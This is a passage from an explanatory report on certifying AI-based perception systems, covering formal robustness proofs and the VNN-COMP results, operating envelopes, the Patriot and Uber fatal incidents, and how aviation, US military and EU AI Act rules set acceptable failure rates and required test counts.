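An annual competition measures the progress of tools that work from a network's parameters. Each problem consists of a network, a claim about it and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for proving the claim or finding a valid counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 claims and refuting 1,182. Like the previous year's winners, it combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound.

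A success rate of 94% sounds better than it is, because researchers often shrink the networks until the tools have a chance. The object detector in the competition is a cut-down version of YOLOv2, the network that the printed T-shirt fooled, and takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels. Other problem sets show how much the size of the network and the permitted changes vary:

| Problem set | Network | Changes the proof must cover |
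|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | Whole ranges of flight situations |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 parameters, images of 32 by 32 pixels | Each pixel by up to 1 step in 255 |
| Indoor objects seen by a robot | Up to 7.4 million parameters, images of 32 by 56 pixels | Camera movements such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees |
| VGG-16, an older image classifier | 138 million parameters | From a single pixel to the whole image |

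The robot's camera is the closest match for the one at the depot, where an ordinary gust of wind would shake the pole by far more than a hundredth of a millimetre.

Networks that are easy to certify also tend to be less accurate. For one problem set, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with the latest methods for making proofs easier. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the best certified accuracy for changes of up to 2 steps was 66%, from a network with an ordinary accuracy of 84%. For changes of up to 8 steps, it was 35%, from a network with an ordinary accuracy of 57%. Networks trained in the ordinary way are well over 90% accurate on the same photographs. A railway that required certificates could therefore end up with a camera that misses more people on a clear day.

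Some newer methods accept weaker guarantees to handle larger networks. Vanderbilt University's tool NNV includes one that gives only a probabilistic guarantee, based on a 2025 paper about networks that label every pixel of an image. In *ZonoGPT* (2026), Duong, Le and Nguyen also started to develop bounds for large GPT models.

The tools can give wrong answers. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one, according to Ladner and colleagues. Vibecheck, which placed second, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant. Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round their results. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, a cautious buyer could run two unrelated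 tools on the final, compressed network and investigate any disagreement.

### What a proof is worth to each buyer

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers how to choose and apply formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system is correct. Under the standard, an analysis can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Inconclusive results complicate procurement because a contract that counted every one as a failure would penalize the maker for the tool's limits, while a contract that ignored them would let the maker choose a weak tool that never finds anything wrong.

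The standard also warns that a local guarantee does not extend to other images. Certificates for a thousand photographs of the track prove nothing about any other photograph. Certified accuracy is therefore a sample statistic, and its value to the railway depends on how well the sample represents the line. Global robustness would cover all possible inputs, but someone has to define which inputs are valid. That is feasible for a collision-avoidance system whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but nobody can specify which combinations of pixels form a valid picture of a railway.

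Following the standard doesn't yet give a European supplier a presumption of compliance with Article 15. Tamponi and colleagues found in 2025 that the EU had adopted only Part 1 of the series, a general overview. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, the project to adopt Part 2, had completed a review stage in January 2023 but was still listed as in development. A lift maker could still include proofs about its door camera in its technical documentation, and a notified body might find them persuasive.

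Aviation has the clearest use for proofs. EASA counts robustness and the absence of unintended behaviour among the main challenges of machine learning, and learning assurance already includes checking whether small input changes cause large output changes. A local robustness proof is a direct way to check this. EASA explored the approach with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace in a 2023 report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*.

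Collins has also given the competition three networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last, based on sensor readings. The claims to prove include:

- **Robustness:** the prediction stays within limits when between 2 and 16 readings change by 5% to 40%.
- **Monotonicity:** the prediction moves in a consistent direction when the readings do, so that, for example, more vibration never means a longer life.
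- **Expected ranges:** readings within certain limits always give a prediction within certain limits.

An engineer can explain what each of these means for the aircraft, which is much harder to do for a change to "every pixel by up to 2 steps". But EASA's concept paper is not definitive guidance, so a manufacturer could not assume that a proof would replace any particular test.

The American military manual does not mention proofs or certified robustness. The Department of Defense manual names these techniques instead:

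| Technique | What it would mean for the depot camera |
|---|---|
| Differential testing | Run two similar networks on the same images and investigate where they disagree |
| Combinatorial testing | Test systematic combinations of conditions, such as rain with glare and a crawling person |
| Fuzz testing | Feed in random and unexpected data and see whether the software fails |
| Negative testing | Feed in invalid data on purpose, such as a half-transmitted image |

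All of these methods search for failures and can miss some. The manual lists the first three only as examples of advanced methods, so a test agency with access to the network's parameters could add proofs. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have helped fund research behind the competition. But a supplier who pays for proofs has no assurance that army testers will take them into account.

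### Weather and enemies ignore the distance

The main objection is that the proofs cover the wrong changes. Dusk can darken a bright pixel by 100 steps, while the best-studied certificates cover changes of only 2 or 8 steps. The patterned jacket completely replaces thousands of pixels. An attacker who can alter every pixel of the depot's video by 2 steps has already broken into the system, and could instead replay footage of an empty fence.

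One reply is to describe the real change mathematically and certify against that. Dimming can be described with one number, the fraction of light lost. A tool could try to prove that the decision stays the same for every loss from 0% to 40%, even though each pixel changes a lot. The ISO/IEC standard gives the similar example of a car image that keeps its label when rotated by up to 5 degrees. But the tiny camera movements in the competition show how hard this can be in practice. Rain has no simple formula, so researchers can train a second network to generate altered images and certify the two networks together, as one competition problem does with slanted handwriting. A proof about rain would cover only the rain that the second network can generate.

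*Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) cites versions of smoothing for patches and for image transformations. In the patch method, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published in 2020, the network classifies the image from one narrow vertical band at a time, and each result counts as a vote. An image 200 columns wide with a band 10 columns wide gives 200 votes, because the band moves one column at a time and wraps around the edge. A patch 20 columns wide can touch at most 20 + 10 − 1 = 29 bands. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up cuts the lead by two, so no pattern on the patch can overturn a lead of more than 58.

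This would be a good defence for a traffic sign with a sticker on it, but it works badly against the jacket because the bands that leave out the jacket also leave out most of the person.

A certificate that covers only small changes can still rule out attacks that tests cannot, because it holds even against methods nobody has invented yet, as long as the attacker stays within the certified distance. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked good in tests. The guarantee is useful where small changes are a realistic threat, or where a few sensor readings are the only inputs. For the depot and railway cameras, a certificate is mainly evidence that the network isn't unusually fragile, and it could not replace a field test on a wet night with soldiers at the fence.

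### Proofs about ordinary code

Proofs about ordinary software can cover much more. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which Anthropic and the company Theorem published in October 2026. Claude wrote the proofs, which total about 180 million lines according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

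The project started from fuzz tests, one of the techniques in the Department of Defense manual. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 of these test programs would exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on every input under 64 megabytes. A local robustness proof, by contrast, covers only inputs close to one image.

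Nobody needs to read 180 million lines to trust the result. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a small, verified program called a proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so it doesn't matter if the AI that writes them makes mistakes. People still have to check that the proven claim is the one they care about. These proofs assume a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, so they would not automatically apply to a camera with a different chip.

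The larger difference is that no exact specification exists for detecting a person in an image. By contrast, "the program does not crash" has an exact meaning for any input, and so does correct decompression, because engineers wrote a specification for it decades ago. OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows its published specification. Similar proofs could help protect the depot camera's code for receiving and unpacking images, which an attacker might otherwise use to take over the system. But a specification for person detection would have to define, pixel by pixel, which images contain a person. If one existed, engineers could program the camera directly instead of training a network.

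## How each system defines the conditions of use

A test result holds only for the conditions tested. A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions in which its makers intend it to work and have shown that it does. For the depot camera, that might be light from noon sun to floodlights at night, temperatures from −20 to 40 degrees, and distances up to 200 metres. If the maker promises 200 metres but has tested only to 120, the envelope ends at 120 metres.

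### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The closest term in the AI Act is "intended purpose", which Article 3 defines as the use the supplier intends, including the specific context and conditions. The supplier of the lift door camera therefore sets these conditions itself. It could specify indoor lobbies with at least 100 lux of light, about as bright as an ordinary corridor, which would exclude the dark lobbies where the camera performs worst. But the definition also covers sales material, so if the supplier's brochure shows the camera at an open-air station, an authority could argue that the intended purpose includes rain and low sun.

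The Act also limits this kind of narrowing through "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a building manager might dim the lobby at night to save electricity. The supplier has to assess and reduce that risk, perhaps by adding a light sensor that makes the doors close more slowly in the dark, but it does not have to make the camera work equally well in low light. The building's owner has to follow the instructions for use.

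### Operational design domains

Driving and aviation use a more detailed written description of the conditions of use, called the operational design domain. The US Department of Transportation introduced the term in its 2016 policy on automated vehicles, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a federal accident report. Under that policy, a developer should state the speeds, roads, geographic area and environmental conditions for which it designed the vehicle.

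EASA's concept paper on learning assurance, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, separates the conditions for the whole system, called the operational domain, from those for its AI component, called the operational design domain. If an aircraft can land in light snow but its runway camera works only in dry weather, the camera's domain is narrower than the aircraft's, and the pilots need another way to find the runway in snow. The camera's domain also includes details that matter only to the camera, such as contrast and blur from vibration.

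The limits can depend on each other. The runway camera might need 5 kilometres of visibility by day and 8 by night, so 6 kilometres would be within the limits at noon but not at midnight. EASA wants experts to check that the list of conditions is correct and complete, but someone still has to work out which image properties affect the network. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that the agency gives only limited guidance on how to derive the component's conditions from the system's.

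### Mission profiles

A military programme starts from a mission profile, a description of what a system will do and encounter throughout a mission. For the patrol vehicle, it might be six hours at night, 60 kilometres of gravel road, four stops with the engine off, an hour of rain and one ambush. The army bases the profile on what it needs the vehicle to do, so the profile may include conditions in which no existing camera works well, whereas a civilian supplier can exclude those conditions.

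The Department of Defense manual requires testers to collect evidence on performance "across the full space" of operations. Their plans must also account for anything in a realistic environment that could push the system outside its expected limits, including deliberate attack. The manual is less clear about how far past those limits testing must go, because it calls for covering these conditions with test cases "within the specific performance envelope(s)". But testers must also check whether users can predict the system's behavior both inside and outside the envelope, which is hard to judge without testing the system outside it.

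A mission profile can also be badly written. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often too broad, too narrow or impossible to test. If the profile requires the camera to work "in all weather", no test could show that it does.

### Can the operator stay inside the envelope?

There is a simple argument for why military tests should go further than civilian ones:

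1. A civilian operator can forbid use outside the envelope.
2. A commander may have to use the system anyway.
3. An enemy has a reason to push the system out of its envelope.
4. Military testers therefore need to know how the system behaves outside the envelope, while civilian assessors mainly need to know where it ends and whether the operator will stop there.

Civilian operators have less control than this assumes. A railway can slow its trains in dense fog, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air when the weather worsens. A ban also works only if someone notices that conditions have changed, and dirt can build up on a door camera's lens for months unnoticed. The Uber test vehicle discussed below could drive itself only on routes that the company had mapped, but the person in the driver's seat, not the software, had to enforce the company's ban on driving in heavy rain or snow.

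Commanders, on the other hand, can often restrict use. The depot's commander can post extra guards on foggy nights. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, the American Patriot missile system had no assigned role against aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its role was to shoot down ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that, after Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, an army briefing recommended operating the system manually and setting aside safe areas for friendly aircraft. However, a crew that approves every shot may be too slow against a heavy missile attack.

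The claim about enemies is the strongest of the three. Suppose the depot camera misses 2% of people in clear weather and 40% in fog, and fog covers the depot on 5% of nights. Someone who arrives on a random night has a 3.9% chance of getting past:

**0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%**

An intruder who waits for fog has a 40% chance of succeeding, and using a smoke grenade removes the need to wait. A thief could also use smoke at a warehouse, so the problem is not purely military, but few people have a reason to use it in a lift lobby.

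The difference is therefore one of degree. An army has more need to know how quickly performance declines outside the operating envelope, but a civilian assessor also needs some of that information wherever people could leave the envelope without noticing or could not stop in time.

### Covering an envelope with tests

To test an envelope, engineers first have to write it down as a list of factors and settings. A list for the depot camera might look like this:

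| Factor | Four settings |
|---|---|
| Light | Noon, dusk, floodlight, darkness |
| Weather | Dry, rain, snow, fog |
| Temperature | Below −10 °C, −10 to 5 °C, 5 to 25 °C, above 25 °C |
| Distance | 25 m, 50 m, 100 m, 200 m |
| Posture | Upright, crouching, crawling, lying still |
| Clothing | Light, dark, camouflage, reflective |
| Direction | Towards the camera, away, left to right, right to left |
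| Background | Grass, gravel, wall, parked vehicles |
| Lens | Clean, wet, dusty, scratched |
| Number of people | One, two, three, four or more |

Ten factors with four settings each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At ten minutes per trial, testing them all without a break would take about 20 years.

Combinatorial testing chooses a much smaller set of trials. The glossary in the Department of Defense manual describes the aim as testing "all possible interactions" of the inputs, but a common compromise is to cover every pair of settings. Ten factors form 45 pairs of factors, and each of those has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of settings, such as fog with crawling:

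**45 × 16 = 720 pairs of settings**

Each trial covers 45 of these pairs, one for each pair of factors, so testers need at least 16 trials. Some pairs have to repeat across trials, so 16 is not enough, but software can find a set of about 30 that covers every pair. Testers can drop pairs that are practically impossible, such as snow above 25 °C.

These 30 trials are a good way to find pairs of conditions that reliably make the camera fail, but they can easily miss a failure that needs three conditions. For example, the camera might detect people who crawl in fog, people who wear dark clothes in fog, and people who crawl in dark clothes, but miss someone who crawls in dark clothes in fog. The ten factors have 120 × 64 = 7,680 combinations of three conditions. Each trial covers 120 of them, so 30 trials cover at most 3,600, less than half.

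Pair coverage is also a poor measure of how often the camera fails. If it misses crawling people in fog 10% of the time, a single trial of that pair has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. Testers would have to repeat the trial many times to estimate the rate. They can also combine only the settings on their list. The list above does not include the patterned jacket, so the camera could pass all million combinations and still be fooled by the jacket.

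### At the boundary

A system that leaves its envelope is less dangerous if someone notices, if it has something safe to fall back on, and if its users know what to expect. The Department of Defense manual, EASA's concept paper and the AI Act each cover some of this:

| | US military testing | EU aviation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Testers support automatic alerts and help detect drift in the data | The system monitors whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within set limits, and someone can check the records later | People who oversee the system must be able to detect anomalies |
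| Fallback | The system can disengage, or return to an earlier version or a safer mode | The planned scenarios must include degraded modes | Suppliers may use backup or fail-safe plans |
| Users | Testers assess whether users can predict the system inside and outside the envelope | The developer states what training and skills it assumes | Overseers must understand the system's limitations |

EASA's monitoring requirements are the most specific. The system has to check both the range and the distribution of its inputs. Suppose the depot camera works in dusk and full light, and 10% of its test images showed dusk. If a floodlight fails and 40% of its images now look like dusk, every image is still within range, but the camera's overall test score no longer predicts how well it will perform.

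Some boundaries are easier to monitor than others. A cheap sensor can measure darkness, but an image of someone in the patterned jacket may have normal brightness and contrast. If a monitor also raises a false warning every 100 minutes, guards on a twelve-hour shift will get about seven, and they may start to ignore its warnings.

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends runtime assurance, in which a simpler monitor watches the system while it runs and switches to a safe fallback when the system nears a limit. For a self-driving patrol vehicle, the fallback could be to stop. The depot's camera could only call the guards, and an intruder could exploit this by setting off smoke at one end of the fence to draw them there, then climbing over the other end.

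### The Patriot shootdowns

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The failures had much to do with Patriot's operating envelope, although its computer classified targets with programmed criteria rather than a trained network.

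The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) is the fullest public account of the first incident. As the Tornado began its descent, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The army had based the classification criteria on many kinds of missile from around the world, so they were broad enough for a descending aircraft to meet. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

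Several safeguards failed at the same time. The battery sent the Tornado an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, called identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado did not answer, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power. The crew did not know about the fault, so they could not use their procedure for flying without IFF. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had limited information about the surrounding airspace. Testing every pair of these conditions might never have combined them all.

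The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on false alarms. US Central Command concluded that they fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

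The Defense Science Board found a broader mismatch. Patriot was largely automatic in case it faced a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, it engaged nine ballistic missiles, almost certainly all successfully, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The roughly 60 Patriot units in the area could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At one misjudgment per million observations, five million observations would produce about five mistakes. The sky contained far more friendly aircraft, and far fewer missiles, than Patriot's operating rules suited, and the enemy had not forced these conditions on it.

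The failure therefore lay mainly in the conditions of use. Tests and exercises had already revealed the problem with identifying aircraft. The army briefing said that the share of aircraft positively identified "remains too low", and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed this. But the board's full report is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone had tested Patriot's automatic mode in such crowded airspace.

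The soldiers who shot down the Tornado deserve little of the blame, since they did what the army had trained them to do. Blame is less clear in the F/A-18 case. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers also violated standard launch procedures, but that the inquiry's public summary did not explain the misidentification.

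### The Uber test vehicle

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was within every limit Uber had set. It was on a mapped city route at no more than 45 miles per hour, the road was dry, and Uber allowed driving at night.

But the software could not anticipate that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a path only if it consistently recognised the person as a pedestrian, and it never did. Each time it changed its mind about what she was, it also discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was moving across the road. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds:

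| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, but not one in the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other" again and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency, then held back from braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of false alarms |
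| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator began to turn the steering wheel |

The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. An attentive driver could have seen the pedestrian 3.9 seconds before impact and stopped in time by braking hard within the next 1.9 seconds. The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's drug-impaired decision to cross there and weak state oversight as contributing factors.

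The operator was the most direct point of failure, but Uber had made that failure more likely by cutting the number of people in each car from two to one and rarely checking the video of its operators. Its software could warn her when the car was about to leave the mapped area, but it gave no early warning here because it did not detect that it was in a situation it could not handle.

Uber's operating envelope was also at fault. It described roads, speeds and weather in detail, but did not restrict the car to places where pedestrians were unlikely to cross mid-block. Uber had therefore defined where it intended the car to work without showing that the car worked throughout that area.

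Uber's tests also failed, although its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block. Those trips did not guarantee that anyone had checked how the software handled such a crossing. A planned trial on a closed track, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, would probably have exposed the weakness without putting anyone at risk.

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research organisation, ran a trial like this after the crash, using the same model of Volvo with its factory-fitted emergency braking switched on. Uber had switched that system off because its radar might interfere with Uber's own. In Thatcham's trial, the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

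## What failure rate each system accepts

No camera detects every person, so each certification system needs a way to decide how many failures to accept. Civil aviation sets numerical limits that get stricter as the consequences get worse. The US military sorts risks on a chart that determines how senior an official must be to accept each one. The EU's AI Act leaves the decision mostly to the supplier.

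### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation regulators start from what a failure would do. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the American guidance on system safety in large aircraft, gives each class of severity its own limit:

| Severity | What the failure does | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³ |
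| Major | Much smaller safety margins, or possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | An overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The limits are orders of magnitude, so the FAA could accept a calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure.

A failure's severity class depends on the rest of the aircraft as well as the part that fails. If a runway camera goes blank on a clear day, the pilots can look out of the window, and the failure is probably minor. If the camera detects a runway where there is a lake, and the autopilot descends toward it through cloud, the failure is catastrophic. A manufacturer can therefore qualify for a higher permitted failure rate by giving the camera less control over the aircraft.

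The figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour comes from a rough division. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall goal is less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. The resulting limit is less strict than it sounds. If 5,000 aircraft of one type each flew 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they would fly 375 million hours in total. Over that time, a single failure condition at the limit would probably never occur, but 100 of them, all at the limit, would cause about 38 accidents.

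Besides setting numerical limits on failure rates, the FAA requires, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely. It introduced the numbers in 1982 to supplement engineers' judgement, and treats meeting them as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

Both rules depend on someone classifying the failure correctly. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct a false activation of MCAS on the 737 MAX, so it rated the failure as less than catastrophic. The ban on catastrophic single failures therefore did not stop Boeing from relying on one sensor.

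The calculation also leaves out sabotage, which the FAA excludes from its definition of external events, so a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour does not protect against an opponent who looks for a way to cause the failure.

### The rank of the person who signs

The American military's main safety standard is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. The department amended it in 2023, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety instruction, still refers to it. The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further measures. To find that authority, engineers first look up the severity and probability of an accident:

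| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

An accident is catastrophic if it could kill one person, disable someone totally and permanently, do serious and irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. The loss of a $10 million drone, the death of a soldier, and an accident that kills 300 people therefore all have the same severity.

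The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering, specifies who may accept each level of risk. The program manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks require acceptance at the level of the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, and high risks require acceptance by the acquisition executive, the service's top purchasing official. A representative of the future users must also agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

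Suppose the army's patrol vehicle drives itself and could run over a soldier. If engineers expect that to happen sometime in a vehicle's life, the risk is high. If adding a separate sensor that stops the vehicle on contact makes a death unlikely but still possible, the risk falls to serious. If the engineers can argue that a death is improbable, the risk falls to medium, and the programme manager can accept it alone.

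No cell in the chart forbids the army from fielding the vehicle. If a civilian design exceeds the limit, the manufacturer normally has to change it, but a military programme can also ask a more senior official to accept the risk. The advantage is that a named person is answerable for the decision. But the programme office does much of the work of estimating the probability, and a lower estimate means it needs fewer people's permission.

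The two systems' numbers are hard to compare because they cover different periods. Aviation's limit is one in a billion per hour, while the standard's probability levels describe the life of an item. The standard generally treats "improbable" as less than one in a million. If a patrol vehicle drives for 10,000 hours in its life, one in a million per life is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times stricter than the aviation limit. If the programme instead means one in a million per six-hour patrol, that is about 170 times looser than the aviation limit. The standard requires each programme to document its numerical definitions, and a buyer should read them before comparing the two systems.

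### Software control categories

The chart needs a probability, and for software nobody has a good one. Engineers can count how often a type of bearing has broken in the past, but a newly trained network has no such record. The standard concedes that estimating the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best". It therefore replaces probability with the amount of control the software has. The examples below assume that the patrol vehicle could kill someone:

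| Category | What the software controls | Example | Criticality index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | It acts, and nothing else can safely step in | Drives too fast for anyone to intervene | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | It acts, but an independent safeguard has time to step in | Drives slowly, with a separate sensor that can stop it | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Someone or something else must complete its command, and there are several independent safeguards | Proposes to move off, after which the driver confirms and two other sensors check the path | 2 |
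| 4. Influential | It gives information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | Suggests a quieter route | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | It has no control and gives no safety information | Counts passers-by for a monthly report | 5 |

The criticality index determines how much analysis and testing the programme must do. For index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the analysis of the code, and index 3 also drops the analysis of the design. Index 4, which applies to less severe accidents, requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires nothing further. If a programme skips any index 1 tasks, it must record the software's contribution as a high risk. The manager then either pays for the missing work or asks the acquisition executive to accept the risk.

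This is a sensible way to deal with an unknown probability, but it fits ordinary software better than neural networks. The same code can run a good network or a bad one, because the difference lies in the trained parameters. Analysing every line of the vehicle's code could therefore fail to reveal that the network misses people who are lying down. The independent test dataset in the department's AI manual partly fills this gap. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis, proposes also replacing the probability in the main chart with a measure of how effective the safeguards are.

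Under these categories, a programme also gets credit for human supervision that may not work. Uber's test car might have been in category 2 because it had an operator, but while she watched television it behaved more like a category 1 system.

### No number in the AI Act

Article 9 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. They must also test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define in advance. Neither Article 9 nor Article 15 sets a numerical failure rate.

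A single acceptable failure rate would make as little sense for all products under the Act as it would for all military AI, but the American military at least specifies who must sign off. Under the Act, the supplier first judges its own product, and only some products then go to a notified body.

A supplier can use an existing scale, such as safety integrity levels, which Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) give as an example of clearly stated thresholds in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Level 1 allows a protective system to fail 1% to 10% of the times someone needs it. Each higher level allows a tenth as many failures, down to between 0.001% and 0.01% at level 4. The lift camera that finds 99.5% of people in a doorway would be in the range for level 2, but its 97% in a dark lobby would put it in level 1. A full assessment would also cover how the maker developed the camera.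 A customer could use the scale to compare two cameras, but someone would still have to decide which level a lift door needs.

### How many trials without a failure

The simplest way to show that a system meets its threshold is a series of trials with no failures allowed. If a camera detects a person with probability *R* in each trial, the chance that it has no misses in *n* independent trials is *R*ⁿ.

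Testers want a camera with reliability *R* or worse to have little chance of passing. If they want confidence *C*, that chance can be at most 1 − *C*:

***R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C***

Taking logarithms gives the smallest number of trials, which testers round up:

***n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)**

| Reliability to show | Confidence | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 16 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |
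| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 95% | About 3 billion hours |

To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below a given limit, a buyer needs close to 3 divided by that limit in trials, all without a failure. A limit ten times lower therefore takes about ten times as many trials.

A result of "90% reliability with 80% confidence" means that a camera with a true reliability of 90% or less would pass the test at most 20% of the time. It is easy to misread as an 80% chance that the camera is at least 90% reliable.

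The test can also reject good cameras. A camera with a true reliability of 95% would have a 56% chance of missing at least one person in 16 trials and failing the test. Testers could allow one miss, but they would then need 29 trials for the same confidence.

A specification might require a camera to find a standing adult in 98 out of 100 trials. By the formula, a camera that does exactly that has shown, with 95% confidence, only that its reliability is at least about 94%.

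### What the formula assumes

The trials must be independent. If testers film one soldier crawling past the fence and count each of the 299 frames as a trial, the number of independent trials is much closer to one, because whatever makes the camera miss the soldier in one frame will probably still be there in the next.

The trials must also include the conditions of use in the right proportions. Suppose a camera never misses anyone in clear weather but misses 40% of people in fog, and fog covers the site 5% of the time. Its true reliability is 98%. If testers run all 299 trials in clear weather, the camera will pass and appear to have shown 99% reliability. If they choose the weather for each trial at random in the right proportions, the camera has only about a 0.2% chance of passing. Testers have no right proportions to use for an enemy who waits for fog, because how often fog occurs doesn't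 determine how often the enemy will attack in it.

Testers also need to know when a failure has happened, which is hard when the software's correct answer takes hours to check. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli point out that checking answers can make each trial much slower than real use.

### Three billion hours

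Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. Flying 1,000 aircraft around the clock would shorten the test to about 340 years, if none of them failed.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar result with a slightly different calculation. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight and found that testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

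They then examined two shortcuts. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, removing bugs from a program had cut its failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08% by the sixth bug. If that trend continued far beyond the data, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

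The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams each write their own version of a program, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to find the same problems hard. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the failures were independent. Ordinary testing can easily miss shared failures. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show none.

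The same problem could affect a railway that adds a second camera to each train. If the makers trained both cameras' networks on the same photographs, neither may have learned to recognise someone lying across the rails. Radar is a better second sensor because it fails for different reasons, although heavy clutter beside the track might still cause errors in both the camera and the radar.

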